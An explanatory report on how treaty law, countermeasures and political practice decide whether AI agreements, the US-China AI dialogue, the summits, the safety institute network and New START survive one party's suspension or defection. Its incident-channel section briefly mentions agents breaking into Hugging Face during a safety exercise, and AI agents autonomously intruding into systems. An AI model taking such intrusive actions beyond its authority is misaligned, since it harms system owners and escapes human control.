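# Whether international AI agreements and dialogue bodies survive when one party suspends or defects

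## What happens in law when a party suspends, leaves or breaks an agreement?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are understandings between governments about how they will develop, test or limit AI systems, or what they will tell each other about them. They range from treaties to declarations, memoranda and regular talks between officials. Any government may later stop taking part, openly or in secret, and may have strong reasons to do so if the agreement restrains frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Much of what remains afterwards depends on politics and technology, but the law determines which obligations the governments still have to each other. The legal rules are decades old and were not written with AI in mind.

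A party *suspends* an agreement when it stops performing some or all of its obligations for a time, while the agreement continues to exist. It *withdraws* when it formally leaves, usually after a period of notice (also called denunciation). *Termination* ends the agreement for all parties, and *expiry* ends it on a date fixed in the text. A party *defects* when it breaks what it agreed, whether or not it tells anyone. Defection does not itself change a party's legal status, so a government that secretly trains a model above an agreed limit is still a party to the agreement.

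Whether an agreement survives is a separate question from whether a party has suspended, left or broken it, and there are three tests for survival. An agreement survives legally if the text still binds. It survives behaviourally if the parties still hold back from what they promised not to do. It survives institutionally if the body or channel it created, such as a standing commission, dialogue or hotline, still works. An agreement can easily pass one test and fail another. Two governments may remain bound by a limit that both are breaking, or go on respecting a limit that expired last year. A commission may still exist in law but not have met for three years, in which case it is *dormant*.

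### Leaving and suspending

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on exit. It entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties, according to United Nations records. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so these rules apply to an American exit only to the extent that they are also customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. The Convention covers written agreements between states that international law governs, whatever they are called. Most of its exit rules are defaults that negotiators can replace with their own.

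Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a party can withdraw from a treaty, suspend it or end it only on a ground found in the treaty or the Convention. Article 54 allows a party to leave as the treaty's exit clause provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, the default under Article 56 is that no party may leave unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Negotiators who leave out an exit clause because they cannot agree on one therefore make departure harder, at least on paper. A withdrawal can still be disputed when a state follows the steps of an exit clause, as shown by the long dispute over whether North Korea ever validly left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

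Under Article 44, a party that uses a right to withdraw from or suspend a treaty must do so for the whole treaty, unless the treaty or the other parties allow something narrower. A government would therefore have no default right to drop an AI treaty's limits on training and keep its incident hotline. That seems unfortunate to me, since the hotline may be the part everyone would like to keep.

Many treaties enter into force only once a set number of states have ratified them. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a treaty does not end merely because its membership later falls below that number, unless its terms provide otherwise.

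Suspension, like withdrawal, needs a legal ground. Article 57 allows a treaty to be suspended, for all parties or only one, if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. Article 58 lets two or more parties to a larger treaty temporarily suspend provisions between themselves. They must notify the other parties, and unless the treaty expressly permits the suspension, it must not affect the others' rights or duties or conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. Two states could probably stop exchanging safety reports with each other on these terms, but they could hardly release each other from a shared cap on training runs, because every other party has a stake in that cap.

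The Vienna Convention gives states no general right to suspend a treaty unilaterally. If the treaty has no clause allowing suspension and the other parties do not consent, a government must rely on another party's breach, impossibility of performance or a fundamental change of circumstances. Without one of these grounds, a government that announces a suspension is failing to perform its obligations. The legal dispute over Russia's 2023 suspension of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, was about whether Russia had such a ground.

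### Breach, changed circumstances and notice

A breach does not end a treaty automatically. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, only a material breach gives the other side the option to end or suspend the treaty. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, or if it repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit. A groundless suspension of the whole treaty may well count as such a repudiation, but a late report on a minor matter would not be a material breach.

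If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. When a treaty has more parties, the options depend on who is responding, because the rules also protect parties that have complied and want to keep the treaty. The other parties may unanimously agree to suspend or terminate it, either between themselves and the defaulting state or among all parties. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state. Any other party may suspend the treaty only if it is of a kind where one material breach "radically changes the position of every party". That party may then suspend the treaty "with respect to itself", which covers its obligations to the complying parties as well as to the defaulting state.

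A treaty of mutual restraint on frontier AI would probably be of that kind. Each government would accept a cap on training because its rivals accepted it, and a large violation by one leading developer would alter the bargain for all. Every complying party could then lawfully suspend its own performance, though none would have to, so one defection could lead to a general collapse. Parties might disagree over whether a breach "radically" changes everyone's position, since a breach by a state with few advanced chips might not matter much to the others. Under Article 60, a single party to a multilateral treaty may only suspend it on this ground, not terminate it or withdraw.

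Being patient with a defector carries a legal risk. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that knows of a breach can no longer invoke it as grounds for ending or suspending the treaty if it then expressly agrees that the treaty continues, or behaves as though it accepts this. A government trying to coax a defector back would be wise to protest the breach in writing at the same time.

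Article 62 of the Vienna Convention makes it hard for a state to leave an AI agreement by citing changed circumstances, even though the technology moves fast. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach brought about. Parties that sign a treaty because AI is advancing quickly will struggle to argue later that they did not foresee rapid advances. A more specific development might qualify, such as a new training method that made a limit on the computing capacity used to train or run a system meaningless, but this would be contested.

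Article 61, on impossibility, is narrower still. A party can invoke it only if an object essential to performing the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and a temporary loss justifies only suspension. Under Article 63, breaking off diplomatic relations leaves the parties' rights and obligations under the treaty intact unless the treaty cannot work without those relations.

A state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds must first notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why, under Article 65. Except in cases of special urgency, it must then wait at least three months. If nobody objects, it may go ahead by a formal written instrument. If somebody objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they have found none twelve months after the objection, Article 66 lets any of them start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General. A contested suspension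 can thus take more than a year to reach even conciliation, which is slow for a field where a training run takes months. However, the delay gives a government time to change its mind without having left, because Article 68 lets it revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect.

### What remains afterwards

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, termination frees the parties from further performance but does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that performance had already created. The same rule applies when a state withdraws from a multilateral treaty, between that state and each of the other parties, from the date the withdrawal takes effect. A state that broke the treaty in March and left in December is therefore still responsible for the March breach. Under Article 43, leaving also does not remove duties the state has under other international law, even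 where the treaty repeats them.

More of a treaty survives suspension than withdrawal. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases the states concerned from performing the treaty towards each other during the suspension, but does not otherwise change their legal relations under it. It also forbids acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. This duty could matter a good deal for AI. A government that suspended its inspection duties and then removed the monitoring equipment from its data centres, or destroyed records inspectors would later need, would find it hard to argue that it had not obstructed resumption.

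Training a model above the suspended limit is a harder case. The training run is not in itself a violation, because the limit doesn't apply during the suspension. But engineers will keep what they learn from it, and a treaty meant to stop anyone from crossing a threshold may have little left to resume once someone has crossed it. The text is unclear on whether this counts as obstructing resumption, so negotiators who care about the answer would have to write it into the agreement.

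### Countermeasures

A state that has suffered a breach may also have a remedy outside treaty law, known as countermeasures. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, set out the rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. This applies to both secret and open defection, though a secret breach has few consequences until somebody finds it. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly merely took note of them, but courts and arbitrators have repeatedly relied on their rules on countermeasures.

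A countermeasure is a normally unlawful step that an injured state may take to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. The Commission's commentary on the chapter, *Countermeasures*, distinguishes this from suspension under Article 60, which lifts the obligation for a time. A countermeasure leaves the obligation in force and excuses the failure to perform it. The commentary also distinguishes countermeasures from *retorsion*, which is unfriendly conduct, such as cutting back diplomatic contacts or ending voluntary aid, that needs no justification because it is lawful anyway.

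Before it responds, the injured state must demand that the other side comply, and must offer to negotiate. Its response must aim to secure compliance and reparation, not to punish, and must be proportionate to the injury and not involve force. The injured state must choose reversible measures as far as it can, and end them once the wrongdoer has met its obligations.

A state's response to a breach need not match the breach exactly, but it must be proportionate. In a 1978 arbitration over air services, France had refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States had responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal found this not clearly disproportionate. In a 1997 case about a joint dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had gone too far when it diverted the river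 in response to Hungary's continuing breach of the treaty.

Under these conditions, some countermeasures suit AI agreements better than others. A state can easily reverse a decision to withhold technical information until the other side complies, but withholding notice of a training run is not easy to reverse because, as the *Countermeasures* commentary observes of notification duties in general, notice is worthless once the activity has happened. The bigger obstacle is that a countermeasure excuses a state only towards the wrongdoer. If one of six parties breaks a cap on training and another responds by breaking it too, the second state is excused towards the first but not towards the other four, to whom it also owed the cap. Countermeasures are therefore suited to duties that a state can stop performing towards one partner at a time, such as giving inspectors access, and poorly suited to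 a common limit.

A state that takes countermeasures also acts at its own risk, because if the other party had not committed a breach, its countermeasures are themselves unlawful. A cautious government will therefore hesitate when evidence of a violation is ambiguous, as it may often be when the violation is a computation inside a closed building.

A state taking countermeasures must still follow any dispute-settlement procedure that covers the dispute and respect the inviolability of diplomats and their premises and archives. In a 1972 case between India and Pakistan, the International Court of Justice held that unilaterally suspending a treaty does not by itself disable its clauses on the court's jurisdiction, since one purpose of such clauses may be to test whether the suspension is valid. It is not clear that a standing commission set up only to exchange information has the same protection.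 Under the *Countermeasures* commentary, however, parties can add protection through a treaty that rules out countermeasures against particular obligations or requires prior authorization for them, as the World Trade Organization does.

### Political commitments and dialogues

These rules do not apply to an agreement that was not intended to be legally binding. The International Law Commission is now working on such agreements, and its drafting committee has provisionally defined one as a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law (Fife 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). The committee chose the word "participants" over "parties". Commitments that AI companies sign fall outside both the Vienna Convention and the Commission's project, which deal with states and international organizations.

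An agreement's title does not settle whether it is a treaty, and a memorandum of understanding may be one. Under the draft text that Fife presented, the test is whether the participants intended to be bound, and a clause stating that the agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not. Without such a clause, one has to weigh all the evidence together. Mathias Forteau, who leads the Commission's work on the topic, listed the usual indicators in his first report (2024). None is decisive on its own, and they include the wording, the presence of final clauses, the rank of those who concluded the agreement, and whether a participant may revoke it unilaterally.

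A participant that stops performing a political agreement breaches no legal obligation under it, and it can leave without legal grounds or notice. Because it has committed no wrongful act, the other participants have no right to take countermeasures. They can only complain or resort to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. A dialogue can also lapse without any announcement because one ministry did not propose a date for the next meeting and the other did not ask for one. A year later, officials may disagree about whether it still exists. If both governments want to meet again, they can do so without depositing an instrument or consulting a parliament.

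Forteau has raised the possibility that the treaty rules on suspension and termination could apply by analogy to non-binding agreements, but this has met resistance inside the Commission. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, was reluctant to take up the question at all, because it risks blurring the line between binding and non-binding agreements. His worry seems reasonable to me. Governments choose political commitments partly because they are easy to leave, and a notice period borrowed from treaty law might lead them to promise less. Such commitments can still be legally relevant. Fife reported that some members thought a non-binding agreement could help to interpret a treaty, for example, and the Commission has left the wider question of legal effects to later sessions.

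### A worked example

Suppose six states, A to F, are parties to an AI treaty. The treaty caps the compute each may use for a single training run, requires them to notify each other of large runs and admit each other's inspectors, and sets up a joint commission. It needed five ratifications to enter into force but has no rule on minimum membership after that. Any party may withdraw on twelve months' notice. At the start, the treaty operates in full within each of the fifteen pairs of parties.

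State A now wants to suspend, and the other five consent under Article 57. While the suspension lasts, A and the five are released from their obligations towards one another, so the five need not send A their notifications or admit its inspectors. The agreement still applies in full among B, C, D, E and F. In practice the suspension gives these five little extra freedom, because each still owes the other four compliance with the cap. A remains a party and must not do anything that would obstruct the agreement from resuming between it and the others.

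B and C then give notice. Their obligations stay the same for the twelve-month notice period, so both must keep performing towards D, E and F. After that, B and C owe no further performance to anyone under the treaty, including each other, but they remain responsible for any earlier breaches. Four parties remain, one fewer than the treaty needed to enter into force, but it stays in force under Article 55. D, E and F still owe each other full performance. If A ends its suspension, its duties resume towards those three but not towards B or C.

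| Stage | Parties | Pairs in full operation | Pairs suspended | Pairs with no treaty between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A suspends with consent | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B and C give notice | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| The notice runs out | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If A instead suspends without consent or a legal ground, the treaty stays fully in force between all fifteen pairs of states. A is in breach towards the other five, which still owe it performance until they use Article 60 or take countermeasures. Acting together, the five could end the treaty with A or end it altogether. Any one of them could also suspend the treaty for itself, if A's breach is material and the treaty is of the kind where such a breach radically changes every party's position. Once B and C have left, the unanimous decision needs only D, E and F. The joint commission's own voting rules and budget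 would determine whether it could still make decisions with three active members, since the Convention has no default rule on quorums.

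## What has happened to AI agreements and dialogues when a government pulled back?

Nearly all current AI agreements and dialogues are political commitments, not treaties. Governments have pulled back from them several times since 2024. It was usually the United States that pulled back, and it rarely announced that anything had ended.

### The United States and China: one session in Geneva

In November 2023, President Joe Biden met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. The meeting included the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, according to a May 2026 account in the Los Angeles Times. The leaders authorized a diplomatic effort, and the Chinese side seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel.

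The effort produced one session, in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials treated worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls on advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was ever as indifferent to the most advanced AI as it claimed. If he is right, the indifference was partly a bargaining position, and Beijing could drop it quickly.

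In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Accounts of the agreement differ in scope, which would matter in a dispute. The Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes a great deal of warning and communications equipment. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, describes an agreement that covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government that put AI into its early-warning system would violate the first version but not the second.

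Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them more laissez-faire about AI and not particularly interested. No second session followed, though neither government announced an end to the talks.

The legal test of survival hardly applies here because the talks created no obligations. As an institution, the dialogue was dormant for about 28 months. The Lima statement may have survived in the governments' behaviour, since neither has publicly disowned it, but it gave neither side a way to check what the other was doing. The talks were easy to let lapse because only the two governments could call the next meeting, there was no secretariat or fixed calendar, and the dialogue had produced little that either side would miss.

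### The revival of 2026

A new AI model prompted officials to quietly explore an emergency channel between Washington and Beijing before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They told the Los Angeles Times that both governments were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that industry and government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. A senior US official said they had not yet decided what form the channel would take or how formal it would be. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

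By early September, the two governments were preparing for talks in the middle of the month. *中美近期将举行人工智能对话* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, relayed a Reuters report that these would be the first formal bilateral talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. But when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for economic consultations, they discussed both trade and AI. The state news agency's report, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end.

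Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Both descriptions are fair, because the two governments had agreed on something but each published its own account of it.

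The table gives the American account as reported in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese account as reported in EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
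| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

The main difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but Beijing still calls it AI. This will probably not matter while the two sides are on good terms, but if they fall out, an official in Washington could argue that an accident with an unremarkable model was not an "SI incident" and needed no alert.

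The two governments have also described the agenda differently. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, but EconoTimes notes that China's public summary listed neither. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### Shenzhen and the missing November session

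Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, alongside a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese account of the meeting, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

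Bessent went further the day after the meeting, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken at face value, this goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement issued after the talks includes it, and the Chinese account does not mention military systems. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Until the two governments answer that, it is hard to say what would count as breaking the understanding.

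It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. The Taiwanese newspaper site UDN then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that officials were preparing it within the trade-consultation mechanism. No other outlet is known to have reported that date, and by early December there was no public confirmation that the session had happened. Officials could cite the leaders' discussion of AI in Shenzhen as meeting the deadline, but that would be a weak claim.

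It is unclear how many sessions the China-US AI dialogue has held. UDN counts the September talks in New York as the first. But on 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry spokeswoman when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, and she suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

### Who answers, and what sets off an alert?

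Bessent and He lead the dialogue. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would oblige either side to use it, or what should happen after an alert. The channel may not be working yet. In late November, the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the two sides as having agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, a weaker commitment than the White House described.

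Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested other thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent autonomously breaking into websites or other online systems in one of the two countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

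These proposals would give different results in real cases. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A similar intrusion into a Chinese platform would clearly call for an alert under Triolo's test, but might not under Chan's if nothing important stopped working. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks an incident involving nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

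Triolo also pointed out that a government cannot warn another about an accident it has not heard of, so each would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to share a report, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Officials could do this work between summits, but much of it does not seem to have begun.

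### Could the channel survive a quarrel?

Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A company or government that fears a report will help its rival will delay the report or leave out details. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was less hopeful. He thought the modest September results might already be near the most the two countries could achieve together, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

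Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity to "reduce the need for ...". The AI dialogue is weak by that measure, since most of what is publicly known about it comes from leaders' meetings and the remarks of one cabinet secretary. The Geneva track also depended on top leaders' political interest and stopped when they lost it.

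The new dialogue has had one modest test. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China threatened to retaliate, but Xi still met Trump three days later and called for coordination on AI safety. On 24 November China extended a suspension of its own export curbs on several critical minerals. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, as saying that Beijing recognises that US agencies have "different practices" and would be patient while keeping its options open.

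Zhou's remark suggests one way a dialogue can survive a dispute. The Treasury leads the AI talks and the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, so Beijing could treat the rules as one department's action and keep talking to the other. Export controls had crowded out the intended subject of the 2024 meeting, but in 2026 Beijing at least left chips out of its account of the leaders' conversation.

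The trade talks probably help the AI dialogue when relations are calm but endanger it when they worsen. He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative already speak regularly, so they can discuss AI without setting up separate meetings. Yicai's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026) reports that on 6 November they held a video call in which the Chinese side protested about recent US economic restrictions and both sides agreed to keep using the mechanism. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if a government walked out of the trade talks, the AI talks would stop too unless somebody deliberately separated them. The two countries' military channels have their own officials and meetings. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that these channels also met in November.

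Relations were worsening again at the start of December. Washington warned American companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused it of "malicious smearing", WPXI reported in *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi were still due to meet in Miami later that month. The dialogue therefore survives as an institution, in that both governments still acknowledge it. This doesn't show that it works, and so far it gives them little to comply with.

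### The summits after Paris

Dialogues with more than two members have done better when a government pulled back, because the others could meet without it. The clearest example is the series of international AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries and organizations, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, although the United States and Britain refused to sign.

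The American and British governments refused for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. No single redraft would easily have satisfied both, because the United States was largely worried about doing too much, while Britain partly wanted the text to do more.

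The series continued, with India hosting the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and Switzerland agreeing to host the one after that. The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with more than eighty others. The host pays for and organizes each summit, and governments can attend without signing the final text. A government that refuses one declaration therefore remains part of the series, and the United States returned without having to reverse any decision.

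However, the New Delhi meeting that the United States came back to was mostly about the benefits of AI and access to it, whereas the Bletchley meeting was about the risks of the most advanced models. Kratsios said in New Delhi that his government rejected global governance of AI, but it could still endorse the declaration because the text was voluntary and required little. The summits passed the institutional test partly by becoming easier to agree with, which is quite different from maintaining an agreement on safety.

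Companies made the most testable commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris meeting. Several, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published theirs around then, even as the US government was turning away from the subject. The commitment therefore survived to some extent in what companies did, but a company could keep its promise to publish a document without holding back from anything it wanted to build.

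### The network of AI safety institutes

The network of government AI institutes faced a greater challenge, because the United States, the government that pulled back, had been its first chair. The institutes test advanced models and develop ways to measure their risks. The network's ten members, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, held their first full meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

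The US institute's standing fell within months. Reuters reported that the American delegation to Paris would not include its staff, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already changed "safety" to "security" in its own institute's name. In July 2025 the network published its third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, and listed the nine members other than the United States as participants.

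The United States stayed in the group, which continued its technical work under a new name. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

The institutes' network is probably the most encouraging case in the record. Each institute has its own budget and domestic duties, so the network needs little shared funding. Its members can run a joint test with whichever institutes take part, and a new coordinator can take over without renegotiating a treaty. Changing the name was also an easy way to keep a government that disliked the old vocabulary. The network cannot require any member to stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in tests, so no government has had to choose between membership and something it wanted more.

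### Britain, Europe and the trade dispute

The United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. In December the press reported that Washington had paused it, mainly out of frustration with British positions on issues other than AI in wider trade talks, including food standards and the digital services tax.

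The memorandum was to become operative alongside substantive progress on a separate trade deal, so the United States could say that this condition was unmet and did not need to suspend anything formally. Britain said it remained committed. It is unclear whether full work under the memorandum ever formally restarted, so its institutional survival is doubtful, and the legal test barely applies. The two countries' AI institutes had a separate agreement from 2024. Keeping technical cooperation in its own agreement seems sensible, because a dispute over food standards then doesn't give either side a ready reason to stop testing models together.

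The EU-US Trade and Technology Council faded more completely. The two sides set it up in 2021, and its members worked on shared AI terminology and a roadmap for managing AI risks. Ministers met six times, most recently in Belgium in April 2024, and appear not to have met since Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Council passes the legal test only because neither side dissolved it, and it fails the institutional test. The shared terminology is still available. Like the Geneva talks, the Council had only two sides, and it depended on ministers who wanted to meet.

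A dormant dialogue can resume. The United States and the EU have had a separate dialogue about China since 2020, which also stopped meeting after September 2024. Senior officials revived it in Brussels in late 2026, under the same US administration that had let it lapse. They met a week after Washington proposed new tariffs on European goods, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*. El Balad's *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل*, citing the State Department, calls this the dialogue's eighth meeting, so the officials kept the old numbering despite a break of more than two years. The dialogue was not about AI, but its revival suggests that a shared worry can bring a dormant dialogue back even during a trade dispute. Alarm over Mythos had a similar effect on the talks between the United States and China.

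### The United Nations goes ahead

The United States has opposed two AI bodies at the United Nations outright, and the other members have gone ahead with them. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, creating an independent scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next month Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

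The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, a month after the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the list. The resolution had already set the Dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, so governments did not have to agree again to convene it.

The voting rule explains much of this. The General Assembly can appoint a panel by majority, whereas the Trade and Technology Council could not act without the United States. The experts also serve in a personal capacity, so a government cannot end the panel's work by recalling an ambassador.

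The panel and the Dialogue can survive more easily, though, because the panel only assesses evidence and the Dialogue only discusses it. Neither can order a company or a government to stop doing anything. US unwillingness also matters more to a panel on AI than it would to most UN panels, since many of the leading developers are American and hold much of the evidence. The panel can publish without US approval but cannot make those companies show it their unreleased models.

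### How much weight can this record bear?

There are fewer than ten cases, and most began in 2023 or later. If a dialogue has met twice and is late for its third meeting, it might be ending, or its officials might be busy. The dialogue between the United States and China is about three months old, so it is too early to judge.

The cases are also not independent, because the United States pulled back in nearly all of them, mostly under one administration that dislikes international regulation and uses trade pressure freely. Bodies with many members survived better than those with two, but we cannot tell from these cases how much of that was due to their design and how much to the preferences of the US government. The cases are even weaker evidence of what would happen if China left.

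A larger problem is that these commitments required little. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but none of these episodes tested it. Under the other agreements and dialogues, a government could stop taking part without breaking a legal duty, so the legal test hardly applied. The behavioural test had almost nothing to measure, because no government in this record had to halt a training run, admit an inspector or delay a valuable model to keep a promise to another government. Nor did any have to decide whether to keep such a promise after a rival had stopped keeping its own.

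## What became of two-party arms treaties after one side suspended them?

The United States and Russia (or the Soviet Union before 1991) have several times had to decide whether to keep to a nuclear arms treaty's limits after the other side suspended or broke the treaty. New START is the most informative case because it formally remained in force for almost three years after Russia suspended it in February 2023.

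### What New START required

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) entered into force on 5 February 2011. It covered strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each country could strike the other. Each side could have at most 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead.

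Satellites can count missile silos fairly well but cannot see how many warheads each missile carries, so under New START the United States and Russia agreed to share that information and allow checks. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published by the American Society of International Law, describes the terms. Each side could make eighteen on-site inspections a year. Twice a year they exchanged figures on their missiles, launchers, warheads and bases, and in between they notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. They also exchanged telemetry, the data missiles transmit during test flights. A Bilateral Consultative Commission was to meet at least twice a year to deal with compliance and implementation.

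By 1 February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged data 42 times, held 19 meetings of the Commission and sent 25,449 notifications, an average of nearly six a day over twelve years.

The US State Department explained in its January 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* that the treaty's checks depended on one another. When inspectors came to a missile base, the host had to declare how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could check at most ten missiles a year this way, a small sample, but the host could not control which missile they chose, so a false declaration carried some risk of discovery. Without the data exchanges, the inspectors would have had no national total to compare with what they saw.

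### How the checks stopped

The inspections stopped first, when both governments halted them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to inspect a site. Within a day Russia used a clause on temporary exemptions to exempt all its facilities. It argued that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. American officials replied that the clause was meant for specific problems at specific sites, and that Russian inspectors had visas and could take commercial flights.

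The Commission was the obvious place to settle this, and the two sides arranged a session in Cairo for late November 2022, the first in a year. Russia cancelled it one day before the opening according to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), or four days before according to the American Society of International Law's article. The treaty's protocol required a session within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia refused to reschedule. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach over both the inspections and the missing session.

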